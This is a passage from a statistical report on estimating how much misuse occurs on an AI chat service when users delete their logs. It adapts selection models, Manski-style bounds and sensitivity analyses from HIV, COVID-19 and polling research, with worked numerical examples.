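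The paper by McGovern and colleagues on interviewer effects shows how much a corrected figure can depend on a technical choice. The usual approach estimates a separate effect for each interviewer, which works badly for those who conducted only a few interviews. The researchers instead assumed that interviewers' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and estimated where each interviewer fell on it. This change lowered the corrected figure for Zambian men from 20.1% to 16.3%. The interval ran from 11.0% to 18.4%, which includes the 12.1% measured among tested men, so refusal may have caused no bias at all.

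They also applied the model to men in Ghana, where HIV was much rarer. The program's best-fitting ρ was close to 1, which would mean that almost everyone who refused was uninfected. The researchers considered this implausible, and averaged over all possible values of ρ to get about 0.6. The prevalence estimate was 1.4% with either value, against 1.6% among tested men.

Later work relaxed the assumption of bell-shaped errors by using copulas, functions that describe how two variables depend on each other separately from how each one varies. The standard model makes the dependence symmetrical, so that the people most likely to have HIV are the least likely to test, and the people least likely to have it are the most likely to test. A copula can allow for other patterns, such as people at high risk avoiding the test while everyone else decides for unrelated reasons. Similarly, in chat logs,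 serious fraudsters might delete everything while people who break minor rules delete no more than anyone else.

McGovern, Baernighausen and colleagues (2015), in *On the Assumption of Bivariate Normality in Selection Models*, showed in simulations that the standard model can be biased when its errors are not normally distributed. But on the Zambian data, different copulas gave similar estimates, at about 21% for men. In *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014), a model whose errors allow more extreme values gave stronger evidence of selection in the data for Zambian men than a model with normal errors.

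Rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, was a harder case for the method, because 73% of the men and 65% of the women whom interviewers reached in 2009 refused the HIV test. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* (McGovern, Marra and colleagues, 2015) raised the estimate from 24% to 33% for women and from 16% to 25% for men. The interval for men was 20 percentage points wide and included the uncorrected figure. The paper also mentions a check on the same population that filled in refusers' HIV status from any test they had taken within a three-year window, which left the estimates essentially unchanged. That check could not cover people who refused every time, so it doesn't show whether the selection model was right about them.

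Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, applied 19 copulas to surveys of 142,706 people in seven countries. Among Tanzanian men, HIV prevalence was 3.8% after ordinary weighting and 7.9% under the best-fitting copula. Some other copulas gave only 4% to 5%. The 7.9% figure implies that about a third of the men who refused were infected, and the researchers said they could not rule out an error in the model. The instrument relies on interviewers with higher consent rates finding more HIV, but in Tanzania they did not find significantly more. The assumed form of the errors may therefore have produced much of the correction.

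The table gives the main results for men.

| Survey | Source and method | Prevalence among tested men | Corrected prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 2007 | Clark and Houle, separate interviewer effects | 12.3% | 20.1% | 18.9–21.2% |
| Zambia, 2007 | McGovern and colleagues, interviewers on a bell curve | 12.1% | 16.3% | 11.0–18.4% |
| Zambia, 2007 | McGovern and colleagues, copulas | 12% | 21% | 16–25% |
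| Swaziland, 2006–07 | Clark and Houle, original procedure | 19.7% | 26.6% | 25.1–28.2% |
| Swaziland, 2006–07 | Clark and Houle, alternative procedure | 19.7% | 23.9% | 22.2–25.5% |
| KwaZulu-Natal, 2009 | McGovern and colleagues, copulas | 16% | 25% | 15–35% |
| Ghana, 2003 | McGovern and colleagues, interviewers on a bell curve | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.2–1.6% |
| Tanzania, 2016–17 | Palma and colleagues, copulas | 3.3% | 7.9% | 6.0–10.6% |

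Clark and Houle treat the estimated ρ as exact, which makes their intervals narrow. They acknowledge this limitation. The measured figure lies outside both Swazi intervals, and each interval excludes the other's point estimate, even though both describe the same men.

AI misuse may be less like the Zambia case than like Ghana and Tanzania, where the outcome was rare and the model gave odd or unstable results. An AI company would have more records, but they would not correct a wrong assumption about the error terms.

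### Finding an instrument for deletion

To use a selection model on chat logs, a company would have to keep a few facts about every deleted conversation, including the value of the instrument. The instrument must affect how much people delete (relevance), which the company can check by comparing deletion shares across the instrument's values. It must also be unrelated to misuse (independence), which the company can't fully check because it lacks misuse labels for the deleted conversations.

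Companies sometimes change how long they keep chats by default, and might do so one country at a time. Such a change would easily pass the relevance test, since most people probably keep the default. Independence is more doubtful. The first countries to change might be those with strict privacy laws, which could also have different rates of misuse. A new model might come out between one country's change and the next. News of shorter retention could also attract people with something to hide. Randomizing the order of countries would help with the first problem, though with few countries, chance differences could still be large.

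Default expiry has another weakness as an instrument. It removes chats regardless of what they contain, so comparing shorter and longer expiry periods gives no information about the chats that users deleted by hand. Suppose the example service starts deleting half of the chats that users have not deleted themselves. Surviving misuse chats fall from 400 to 200 and benign ones from 89,100 to 44,550, so the retained misuse rate stays at 0.447%. The Heckman model would then fit the data perfectly with a ρ of zero and a prevalence of 0.447%, as if selective deletion did not exist. A useful instrument has to change what users themselves choose to delete.

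Randomly varying the position of the delete button is the best of the three candidates. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, which HIV researchers had to assume when survey managers assigned interviewers. Palma and colleagues recommend assigning interviewers at random for this reason. The company should randomise by account, not by chat, because someone who saw the button move between chats might change their habits.

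The main remaining threat to independence is that a prominent delete button could encourage people to ask for things they otherwise wouldn't. The company could partly check this by running a classifier on every conversation before anyone deletes it and comparing the share flagged in each group. It could also give one group a more visible button and leave the other group's as it is, so that deletion doesn't become harder for anyone.

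Moving the button might also have little effect. If it changed the odds of deletion by a tenth instead of a half, the company would need nearly 70 times as many conversations to estimate the prevalence equally well, which only a large service could manage. Giving people a reason to keep their chats might have a stronger effect. In HIV research, *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* used a gift voucher instead of interviewer identity as the instrument. But rewarding people for keeping their chats could change what they type.

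App version is the weakest candidate instrument. Two versions may have different delete menus, which could affect whether people delete their records, but people choose when to update and which device to use. Someone running many accounts for fraud might stay on an old version because their scripts depend on it, or avoid the app altogether. Any difference in misuse between versions could then reflect who uses them. The exception would be a new version that the company offers first to a random set of accounts. Comparing accounts by the version the company offered them, whether or not they installed it, would make the design much like the randomised button.

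### Users who always delete

An instrument gives information only about people whose behaviour it changes. Some misusers will delete their chats wherever the button is, so neither group's surviving records include those chats. The model estimates these people's misuse by assuming that they follow the same pattern as people whose decision to delete depends on the button's position.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 misuse conversations at the example service come from people who always delete. The others delete 20% of their misuse when the button is next to the chat and 10% when it is in the menu. Accounts with the button next to the chat still keep 400 misuse conversations, but those with it in the menu now keep only 450. Benign deletion falls from 10% to 5.3%, as before. An analyst who again assumes the same proportional change in the odds of deletion for misuse and benign chats would estimate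 the prevalence at 0.52%, when it is really 1%. The estimate is only slightly above the retained rate of 0.447% and includes almost none of the misuse from people who always delete. The model would still fit the records perfectly, so the analyst would see no sign of the error.

HIV surveys have the same problem. In KwaZulu-Natal, an interviewer who did better than three-quarters of the others persuaded only about 40% of people to take the test. Most people would probably have refused nearly any interviewer, so the corrected prevalence depends heavily on the model's assumptions about them. In their work on interviewer effects, McGovern and colleagues point out that interviewers who persuade everyone would remove the need to extrapolate. In Zambia, 21 of the 89 interviewers had perfect records, but each of them had conducted fewer than 10 interviews. An analyst unwilling to extrapolate could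 use the instrument without a model, but would get only upper and lower limits on the prevalence.

For AI misuse, the extrapolation would be hardest to defend for people planning serious crimes, who matter most. They have a reason to look for the delete button or to use a temporary chat from the start, while a teenager trying out a jailbreak may delete the chat only if the button is easy to find.

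### Shadow variables and the time until deletion

A shadow variable is almost the reverse of an instrument. Sun and colleagues describe it as a variable recorded for everyone that is associated with the outcome but unrelated to missingness once the outcome and other observed facts are known. The automatic flag discussed earlier, which a company could keep after erasing a chat, would be a shadow variable if it met these conditions. Its advantage over an instrument is that it covers people who always delete their chats, because the classifier that sets the flag runs before they can delete anything.

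The first assumption likely to fail is that flagging a misuse chat doesn't affect whether the user deletes it. If users see a warning or a refusal whenever the classifier flags a chat, they will probably delete flagged misuse more often than unflagged misuse. Suppose the classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 misuse conversations at the example service, and users delete 540 of those and 60 of the 200 it missed. The classifier's true detection rate is 80%, but only 260 of the 400 surviving misuse chats, or 65%, are flagged. With flags on 2% of benign chats and 2.78% of all conversations, an analyst using the 65% rate would calculate a prevalence of 0.78/63, or 1.24%, when the true prevalence is 1%.

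A classifier that runs silently would avoid most, but not all, of this error. A user who plans to delete a chat may write more bluntly than one who plans to keep it, or may know how to phrase requests so that the classifier misses them. In either case, the classifier would flag deleted and surviving misuse at different rates.

Survey researchers also learn about people they never reach from those they reach only after several attempts. Callback models assume that responses change in a regular way as people get harder to contact, so the trend from the first visit to the third indicates what further visits would have found. For chat logs, the time until deletion would take the place of the number of visits. The company could take the chats from a single day, count the misuse chats that remain one day later and again two days later, and use the decline to estimate how many there were at the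 start.

If users delete 20% of their remaining misuse chats each day, 1,000 chats will fall to 800 after one day and 640 after two. An analyst who sees the drop from 800 to 640 can infer the 20% daily loss and calculate that there were originally 1,000. This method requires only early and frequent samples, not an instrument or an experiment.

With deleted chats, the assumption that early and late deletion follow the same pattern would fail first. Someone who asks for a phishing email and deletes the chat within minutes is probably hiding it, while someone who deletes a chat the next day may be clearing out old ones. Suppose users delete 500 of 1,000 misuse chats within the first hour, and the rest disappear at 10% a day. The analyst would count 450 after one day and 405 after two, and would estimate that there were originally 500, half the true number. Taking the first sample within minutes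 would help, but temporary chats might never be available to sample.

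## Bounds that assume little about the deleted records

A selection model gives a single estimate, but the analyst must first assume a pattern of deletion that can't be confirmed from the records. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski proposed that analysts first work out which answers are possible if they know nothing about the missing records, then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. The results are bounds, the lowest and highest prevalence compatible with the data and the stated assumptions.

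### With no assumptions

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the bounds by splitting the population into observed and missing cases. For misuse, this gives

p = q(1 − δ) + mδ

where m is the share of misuse among the deleted conversations. The company can measure everything on the right except m, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If no deleted chat was misuse, the prevalence is q(1 − δ), the retained misuse as a share of all conversations. If every deleted chat was misuse, it is q(1 − δ) + δ. At the example service, users deleted 10.5% of conversations and the retained misuse is 0.4% of all conversations, so the prevalence is between 0.4% and 10.9%.

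The distance between the bounds equals the share of chats that were deleted. Labelling more chats can't reduce it, because a service with ten times as many chats also loses ten times as many.

Bounds like these are least informative when the outcome is rare. In the 2007 Zambian HIV survey, 28% of eligible men had no test result, and 12.2% of those tested were infected. The bounds for all eligible men would be about 8.8% and 36.8%, so the upper bound is about four times the lower. The example service lost a much smaller share of its records, but its upper bound is 27 times its lower bound.

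An analyst also needs to know what share of the records was deleted. Without that figure, someone who has only a released sample of chats can't rule out any prevalence. Companies could fix this by publishing the share, which would reveal nothing about any individual user.

These bounds also assume that the chats are labeled correctly. The classifier described earlier, with its 0.5% false-alarm rate, would flag 805 of the surviving chats, and an analyst who counted them all as misuse would put the floor at 0.8%. If human reviewers read those 805 chats and confirmed 360 as misuse, the floor would be 0.36%. That floor would hold no matter how much misuse the classifier had missed, but the ceiling would have to allow for the missed cases.

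### Adding assumptions one at a time

The mildest assumption is that people delete misuse chats at least as often as benign ones. The misuse rate is then at least as high among deleted chats as among retained ones, so the lower bound on the overall rate rises from 0.4% to 0.447%, the rate among retained chats. The upper bound stays at 10.9%.

A company could support this assumption by keeping safety flags after erasing the text and comparing how often users delete flagged and unflagged chats. The assumption could still be wrong for some kinds of misuse, since people who collect jailbreaks may keep the ones that work. It could also be wrong for a whole archive if the company keeps flagged chats longer than others. The misuse rate among retained chats could then be an upper bound on the true rate instead of a lower bound.

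Lowering the ceiling requires assuming a limit on the share of misuse that users delete. If they delete at most 90% of it, the 400 surviving cases are at least a tenth of the total, so the prevalence is at most 4%. The ceiling depends heavily on this limit, falling to 2% if the limit is 80% and rising to 8% if it is 95%. Any limit above 96.3% would have no effect, because even if all 10,500 deleted chats were misuse, they would make up only 96.3% of the 10,900 cases.

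A one-off study could provide evidence for a limit on how much misuse users delete. Reviewers would confirm some flagged misuse on the day users typed it, then count how many of those chats still existed a month later. If 40% did, and the classifier catches at least a quarter of all misuse, then at least 10% of all misuse survives, even if users delete every case the classifier missed. The weak point is the detection rate, which the company would know only for the kinds of misuse in its test set.

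The ceiling also falls if many of the deleted chats were benign. If users delete at least 9% of benign chats, the 89,100 that survive came from at least 97,900, so at most 2,100 chats were misuse, or 2.1%. If the minimum is 5%, the ceiling is 6.2%. The company could estimate the benign deletion rate from volunteers who let researchers see what they delete. Volunteers probably care less about privacy than other users and delete fewer benign chats, so their rate could be used as a cautious minimum.

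Each group defined by an instrument has its own bounds on prevalence. If the instrument is unrelated to misuse, the prevalence is the same in every group, so it must lie within every group's bounds. The floor is therefore the highest of the groups' floors, and the ceiling is the lowest of their ceilings. For example, if retained misuse makes up 0.3% of all conversations in one group and 0.5% in another, the prevalence is at least 0.5%.

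Random assignment is the best evidence that an instrument is unrelated to misuse. In the earlier experiment with a delete button, the bounds are 0.4% and 10.9% when the button is next to the chat, and 0.57% and 6.2% when it is in a menu. The prevalence must be within both ranges, so it is between 0.57% and 6.2%. This is far less precise than the selection model's estimate of 1%, but it doesn't depend on the model's assumption about the odds of deletion. In the earlier case where some misusers always delete their chats, the model's estimate was only 0.52%, while the bounds would be 0.45% and 6.2% and would still include the true value.

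Checking that the groups' bounds overlap is a weak test of the instrument. The lower bounds are below 1% and the upper bounds are above 6%, so the ranges would overlap even if one group had several times as much misuse as the other.

The table shows the bounds for the example service as the assumptions accumulate. In the last row, the first assumption applies to both groups, and the next two apply to the group with the button next to the chat.

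| Assumption, added to those above it | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 10.9% |
| Users delete misuse at least as often as benign chats | 0.447% | 10.9% |
| Users delete at most 90% of misuse | 0.447% | 4% |
| Users delete at least 9% of benign chats | 0.447% | 2.1% |
| The button's position does not affect misuse | 0.61% | 2.1% |

The two assumptions that lower the ceiling do most of the narrowing, and no company has published evidence for either.

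### Infection rates in April 2020

By 6 April 2020, only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a COVID-19 test, so health agencies knew the infection status of very few people. Manski and Molinari (2020) showed in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* that, without further assumptions, the upper and lower bounds on the share of people ever infected were more than 98 percentage points apart in all three places.

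Manski and Molinari narrowed their bounds mainly by assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. This assumption was easy to defend because testing was largely restricted to people with symptoms or close contact with a known case. They also assumed that every positive test was correct and that between 10% and 40% of negative tests were wrong. The share of people ever infected can't fall over time, and they used this fact to raise the lower bounds slightly.

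| Place, 6 April 2020 | Positive results among people tested | Bounds on the share ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

The ceilings depend heavily on the assumption about test errors. In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. If 40% of the negative results were wrong, another 32.2% of the people tested were infected, for a total of 51.7%. If at most 10% of the negatives were wrong, the ceiling would be 27.6%. Manski and Molinari had no firm evidence for the 40% figure and based their range on medical opinion, press reports and experience with flu tests.

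More testing made little difference at first. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) gives bounds of 0.4% and 52.5% for Illinois on 24 April.

In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April. Even these wide bounds ruled that figure out as the death rate among everyone infected, which Manski and Molinari calculated was at most 8.6%.

This kind of assumption is much less useful for AI misuse. Untested people were probably infected less often than tested people, and assuming so lowered the upper bound on the infection rate, where most of the uncertainty was. Deleted chats probably contain more misuse than retained ones, so the equivalent assumption raises the lower bound, which was already close to the misuse rate in retained chats. The assumption that the rate can't fall over time also doesn't apply to a monthly misuse rate. It would apply to the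 share of a fixed group of accounts that had ever been used for misuse.

### HIV surveys with an instrument

Researchers have also used bounds on the HIV surveys discussed earlier. *Implementation of Instrumental Variable Bounds for Data Missing Not at Random* (Marden, Wang and colleagues, 2018) keeps the instrument but drops the extra, usually untestable assumption that selection models make, so it gives a range instead of a single estimate. The paper comes with a spreadsheet that calculates the bounds and checks for evidence of selection bias, and it demonstrates the spreadsheet on the 2007 Zambian survey.

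In *Some Remarks on Estimands*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, one of Marden's co-authors, reports results for the Zambian men from a related method. His instrument was the interviewer's identity, limited to the 54 interviewers who had each visited at least 50 households. The 95% interval for the bounds ran from 14% to 27%, about half the width of the range with no assumptions. Its lower end is above the 12.2% measured among tested men, which suggests that infected men were more likely to go untested.

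The result depends on the instrument being valid. In Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel (2019), *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Tchetgen Tchetgen says that survey managers sent out the Zambian interviewers at random. The instrument would have been invalid if they had sent the most persuasive interviewers to places with high refusal and high infection rates. Twelve teams carried out the survey in seven local languages, so each interviewer probably worked in only part of the country, and some differences between interviewers could reflect where they worked.

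An instrument had an even larger effect in Malawi. *HIV Prevalence Estimation in the Presence of Missing Data* (De Cao, 2011) studied a survey in which about 40% of people had no HIV result in 2004. With no assumptions, prevalence could be anywhere from 3% to 46%. Results from other years lowered the upper bound to 31%, because someone who is infected stays infected. Using the interviewer's age as an instrument narrowed the range to between 5% and 9%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from assuming that the interviewer's age had no connection with infection, and a company should be wary of an instrument that narrows its range this much.

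Adegboye, Fujii and colleagues, in *HIV Estimation Using Population-Based Surveys with Non-Response*, tried to rely less on any single instrument. They took five candidates from the Zambian survey, including the interviewer's experience and whether the interview was in the respondent's own language, and assumed that at least three were valid. Any set of three must then include at least one valid instrument, so a range covering the bounds from all three must contain the true prevalence. They calculated this range for every set of three and kept only the values that fell within all of these ranges.

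In simulations with a true prevalence of 15%, the method gave narrower intervals than the bounds with no assumptions, while ordinary imputation nearly always missed the true value unless both the non-response and the selection were mild. The method still relies on an untestable assumption about how many of the instruments are valid. One of the five instruments was whether the respondent knew someone who had died of AIDS, which could easily be related to the respondent's own risk.

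### Adding sampling error

Bounds describe what remains unknown even with unlimited data. If a company labels only a sample of its surviving chats, it also has to allow for chance errors in the bounds themselves. In 2004 Guido Imbens and Manski devised an interval for this, which *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) sets out:

from floor − c × (standard error of the floor) to ceiling + c × (standard error of the ceiling)

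For 95% confidence, c is about 1.645 when the bounds are far apart, because the true value can be close to only one end, and only an error at that end could exclude it. As the bounds come together, c rises to the usual 1.96. Francesca Molinari warns in her survey of the field, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), that an interval with c fixed at the one-sided value may not always be reliable.

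If the example service labelled a random 10,000 of its surviving chats, the interval would run from about 0.3% to 11.0%, slightly wider than the bounds of 0.4% and 10.9%. Labelling every surviving chat would remove the extra width but leave the 10.5-point gap between the bounds. Manski and Molinari reported no sampling error for their infection rates because they had complete counts of tests.

An instrument with many groups needs a different method. Suppose a company tried 50 menu designs, each with 2,000 conversations, and none of them affected deletion. Each group should have about eight surviving cases of misuse, or 0.4% of its conversations, but the highest of the 50 would typically have about 15 by chance. Using that group's rate as the floor would give 0.75%, almost twice the correct value. Tchetgen Tchetgen says more generally that bounds defined by a maximum and a minimum require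 special care, and that suitable methods exist.

### The complaint that bounds are too wide

Statisticians have long complained that bounds like these are too wide to use. William Cochran, who had helped develop an early version in the 1950s, later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful, according to Manski. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) describes bounds without additional assumptions as often too wide to be informative. In a 2010 Zambian survey of 33,798 adults, for example, HIV prevalence would be 11.7% if everyone with a missing result were uninfected and 43.5% if they were all infected, according to *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*.

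Manski replies that the bounds are wide because the data show so little, and that narrowing them requires further assumptions. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Researchers who disagree about why records are missing can still agree on the widest bounds, then argue openly about which further assumptions to accept. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting a single figure based on a doubtful assumption.

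Manski's critics can fairly say that leaving out a reasonable assumption makes the range wider than it needs to be. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* obtained much narrower ranges for COVID-19 than Manski and Molinari did, by assuming more about who got tested. But the paper warns policymakers that allowing for doubt about its model would widen those ranges. The disagreement is therefore partly about which range to report first, and an AI company could report both.

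Decisions don't always require a single figure. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best decision is smallest. Suppose a new safeguard is worth adding only if misuse exceeds 1% of conversations, and the gain or loss is proportional to the distance from 1%. If the prevalence is between 0.447% and 4%, adding the safeguard could be wrong by at most 0.55 percentage points and leaving it out by up to 3, so the minimax regret choice is to add it.

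If the company can treat accounts differently, then under the rule it would apply the safeguard to about 84% of them. Choosing those accounts at random would also let the company measure how well the safeguard works. The 84% share would fall to about two-thirds if the ceiling were 2.1%, so the company would still have to decide how much misuse it believes users delete.

### An alarm and a trend

Bounds alone can settle some questions. If a company has promised to investigate whenever misuse exceeds 0.25% of conversations, the example service has passed that threshold, because its lower bound is 0.4% without any assumption about deletion. The company therefore can't avoid the investigation by disputing who deletes which records. If the threshold were 5%, the service would be below it, provided the company could show that users delete at most 90% of misuse. If the threshold were 1%, even all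 the assumptions in the earlier table wouldn't be enough to determine whether the service had passed it.

Establishing whether misuse fell between two quarters is much harder. Suppose the service has 100,000 conversations in each quarter and users delete 10,500 of them each time, but surviving misuse falls from 400 cases to 200. With no assumptions about the deleted records, prevalence is between 0.4% and 10.9% in the first quarter and between 0.2% and 10.7% in the second, so it could have fallen by as much as 10.7 percentage points or risen by as much as 10.3.

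Adding the first two assumptions in the table gives a range of 0.447% to 4% for the first quarter and 0.22% to 2% for the second, which still overlap. Proving that the rate fell this way would require the number of surviving cases to drop from 400 to 44 or fewer.

An assumption about how much the deletion rate changed would be more useful here than one about the rate itself. If surviving misuse halves while the total number of conversations stays the same, the prevalence must have fallen unless the share of misuse that survives also dropped by half or more, for example from 40% to 20%. An analyst who can rule out such a drop can report a fall in prevalence without knowing the prevalence in either quarter. Ruling it out would be hard if the company had made temporary chats more prominent between the two quarters.

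## Sensitivity analyses and what they need to be credible

A company that knows only that misuse is between 0.4% and 10.9% of conversations will usually want a more precise estimate. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst represents how selective deletion is with a single number, calculates the prevalence for each plausible value of that number, and reports the value at which the conclusion would change. Readers who disagree about deletion can then look up the estimate that fits their view.

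### One unknown, written two ways

The misuse deletion rate, d1, is the obvious number to vary. Retained misuse at the example service is 0.4% of all conversations, so the formula p = q(1 − δ)/(1 − d1) becomes 0.4% divided by the share of misuse that is not deleted. The table also shows what each value of d1 implies about the 10,500 deleted chats.

| Misuse deletion rate (d1) | Prevalence | Misuse among deleted chats | Benign deletion rate (d0) | Odds of misuse, deleted against retained |
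|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 8.8 times |
| 60% | 1% | 5.7% | 10% | 13.5 times |
| 80% | 2% | 15% | 9.1% | 40 times |
| 90% | 4% | 34% | 7.2% | 116 times |
| 95% | 8% | 72% | 3.2% | 584 times |

The estimated prevalence rises slowly and then very steeply as d1, the share of misuse that users delete, increases. This is because each surviving case represents 1/(1 − d1) original cases, which is two when d1 is 50% and 20 when it is 95%. Raising d1 by one percentage point adds about 0.03 points to the estimated prevalence when d1 is 60%, but 2 points when it is 95%.

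The second way to express the unknown is to compare the odds of misuse in deleted chats with the odds in retained ones, as in the last column. The retained chats contain one misuse case for every 223 benign ones. If the odds are 13.5 times as high among deleted chats, those contain one for every 16.5, which makes the overall prevalence 1%. The odds of deletion are also 13.5 times as high for misuse chats (60 to 40) as for benign ones (10 to 90).

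Multiplying the odds in this way is a simple case of exponential tilting, which Andrea Rotnitzky, James Robins and Daniel Scharfstein used in the late 1990s to study people who drop out of medical research. The analyst starts with the outcomes in the observed records, multiplies the weight of each outcome y by e^(γy), and rescales the weights to add up to one. If y is 1 for misuse and 0 for anything else, this multiplies the odds by e^γ, so a factor of 13.5 means a γ of 2.6. Tilting is more useful when misuse has degrees. If severity is scored from 0 to 3 and e^γ is 3, the analyst multiplies the weights of the three levels of misuse by 3, 9 and 27 before rescaling, and so assumes that people delete the worst chats most.

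The second form is also a pattern-mixture model, which describes the observed and missing records separately and averages them according to their shares. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) credits this approach to a 1993 paper by Roderick Little and a 1986 one by Glynn, Laird and Rubin. A selection model instead uses the prevalence of misuse among all conversations and the chances that misuse and other conversations are deleted. For a yes/no outcome with no other variables, the two models contain the same information, so an analyst can use whichever is easier to judge. A fraud investigator, for example, might be able to judge how often fraudsters delete their chats but not what share of deleted chats are fraud.

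### The value that would overturn a claim

Suppose the company wants to say that misuse is below 2% of conversations. A tipping-point analysis finds the value of the unknown at which this stops being true:

tipping point = 1 − q(1 − δ)/2% = 1 − 0.4%/2% = 80%

The claim is correct unless users delete at least 80% of misuse, in which case at least 15% of deleted chats would be misuse, compared with 0.447% of retained ones.

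Whether a deletion rate of 80% is implausibly high depends on who misuses the service. If two-thirds of misuse came from people who always use temporary chats, and everyone else deleted the records of 40% of their misuse, the overall rate would be 80%. A company could reasonably doubt that rate if it knew most of its misuse came from teenagers trying out jailbreaks, but not if it suspected organised fraud.

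The company should also allow for sampling error. If it labelled 10,000 surviving chats and found 45 cases of misuse, the 95% confidence interval for the misuse rate among surviving chats would have an upper limit of about 0.6%. Using that figure lowers the tipping point from 80% to 73%.

### A safeguard that prompts deletion

A claim that misuse fell depends on two deletion rates, one for each period. In the earlier example, surviving misuse fell from 400 cases in one quarter to 200 in the next. Suppose the company had introduced a safeguard between the two quarters that refuses harmful requests and displays a warning. Some users will delete a chat because they realize from the warning that the company has noticed it.

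Misuse still fell unless this at least halved the share of it that survives. The table gives the tipping point for three starting rates.

| d1 before the safeguard | d1 after it at which misuse did not fall | Increase in the odds of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 3.5 times |
| 60% | 80% | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 90% | 2.25 times |

For any starting deletion rate below 100%, the odds of deletion would have to more than double to explain all of the apparent fall in misuse. If they rose by less, misuse would still have fallen, but by less than it appears. For example, if d1 rose from 60% to 70%, misuse would have fallen by a third, from 1% to 0.67%.

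The company can calculate a minimum fall in misuse if it knows how often misuse triggers a warning. Suppose 30% of misuse does, and people who see no warning delete as much as they did before. Even if everyone who saw a warning deleted the chat, the share of misuse cases that survive could drop by at most 30%. Since the number of surviving cases dropped by 50%, misuse itself must have fallen by at least 29%, whatever d1 was.

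This argument gets weaker as the safeguard detects more misuse. If 80% of misuse triggered a warning, the surviving share could drop by as much as 80%, and misuse could have risen to 2.5 times its earlier level. The argument also fails if people hear about the safeguard and start deleting chats in which they saw no warning. Testing the safeguard on a random half of accounts would not solve the problem, because people who got warnings would still have an extra reason to delete their chats.

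### Tests against known answers

Statisticians have checked one kind of sensitivity analysis against surveys and polls where the true values are known. Rebecca Andridge, Brady West, Little and two colleagues introduced the version for yes/no outcomes in *Indices of non-ignorable selection bias for proportions estimated from non-probability samples* (2019).

The analyst first uses the observed records to predict the outcome from facts known for the whole population, such as age and education. This prediction is called the proxy. The analyst then compares the average proxy in the observed records with the average in the rest of the population. If people who answered a vaccine survey are older and better educated than the public, and such people get vaccinated more often, the survey has probably overestimated uptake.

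How far to correct the estimate depends on a parameter, φ, that runs from 0 to 1. At φ = 0, selection depends only on the proxy, so the data are missing at random and ordinary weighting would work. At φ = 1, selection depends only on the outcome itself, which is the assumption behind the shadow variables described earlier. The data can't show which value is right. To convert the gap in the proxy into a gap in the outcome, the analyst multiplies it by

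(φ + (1 − φ)r) / (φr + (1 − φ))

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the outcome in the observed records. Both gaps are in standard deviations, and for a yes/no outcome the second gap applies to a hidden bell-shaped score like the one in Heckman's model. The multiplier is r at φ = 0, 1 at φ = 0.5 and 1/r at φ = 1. With a strong proxy (r = 0.8), it ranges only from 0.8 to 1.25. With a weak one (r = 0.25), it ranges from 0.25 to 4, so the corrected estimate could be almost anything.

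Hammon and Zinn (2025) were the first researchers outside the original group to test the index, in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*. They treated 10,963 respondents to a German social survey as a complete population. Their biased sample was the 3,381 respondents who used the internet privately and were strongly interested in politics. They tried to correct the sample's estimates of ten characteristics, and the range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 included the true error for eight of them. Using the midpoint, φ = 0.5, as a single correction would have reduced the average error from 7.7 percentage points to 2.3. The table shows six of the ten characteristics.

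| Characteristic | True share | Error before correction (points) | Error after midpoint correction (points) | Correlation with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above €1,500 a month | 43.8% | +17.9 | +1.8 | 0.74 |
| No trust in other people | 37.0% | −11.9 | +3.5 | 0.29 |
| Voted in the last federal election | 84.1% | +8.6 | +2.5 | 0.41 |
| Union member | 13.3% | +2.2 | −0.8 | 0.20 |
| Catholic | 25.3% | −2.2 | −3.9 | 0.47 |
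| Has children | 71.4% | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.71 |

The correction made the last two worse, even though the proxy for having children was one of the strongest. In both cases the proxy's average was nearly the same inside and outside the sample, so the method had almost no bias to detect. The proxy and the characteristic also affected selection in opposite directions, which the method assumes doesn't happen. Hammon and Zinn concluded that a clear difference in the proxy between the two groups seemed even more important than a very high correlation.

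*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) applied the method to the two surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake, by 17 and 14 points in May 2021. The proxy used only age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and its correlation with vaccination ranged from about 0.25 to just over 0.5. The corrected intervals included the official count in every wave of both surveys, while the published intervals did so only twice. The midpoint correction was close to the official count in every wave of the Facebook survey, but it overcorrected the early waves of the Household Pulse survey, when that survey's bias was smaller. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count, the Pulse survey's intervals averaged about 40 points wide.

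Results for election polls were more mixed. *Evaluating Pre-Election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-Ignorable Selection Bias* (West, 2022) compared corrections to 18 American and British polls with the actual results. On a measure that combined bias and uncertainty, the new method was best in 10 polls, the pollsters' own weights in 4, and no correction in 4. In an earlier test on smartphone users, the method's range included only 10 of 16 known errors.

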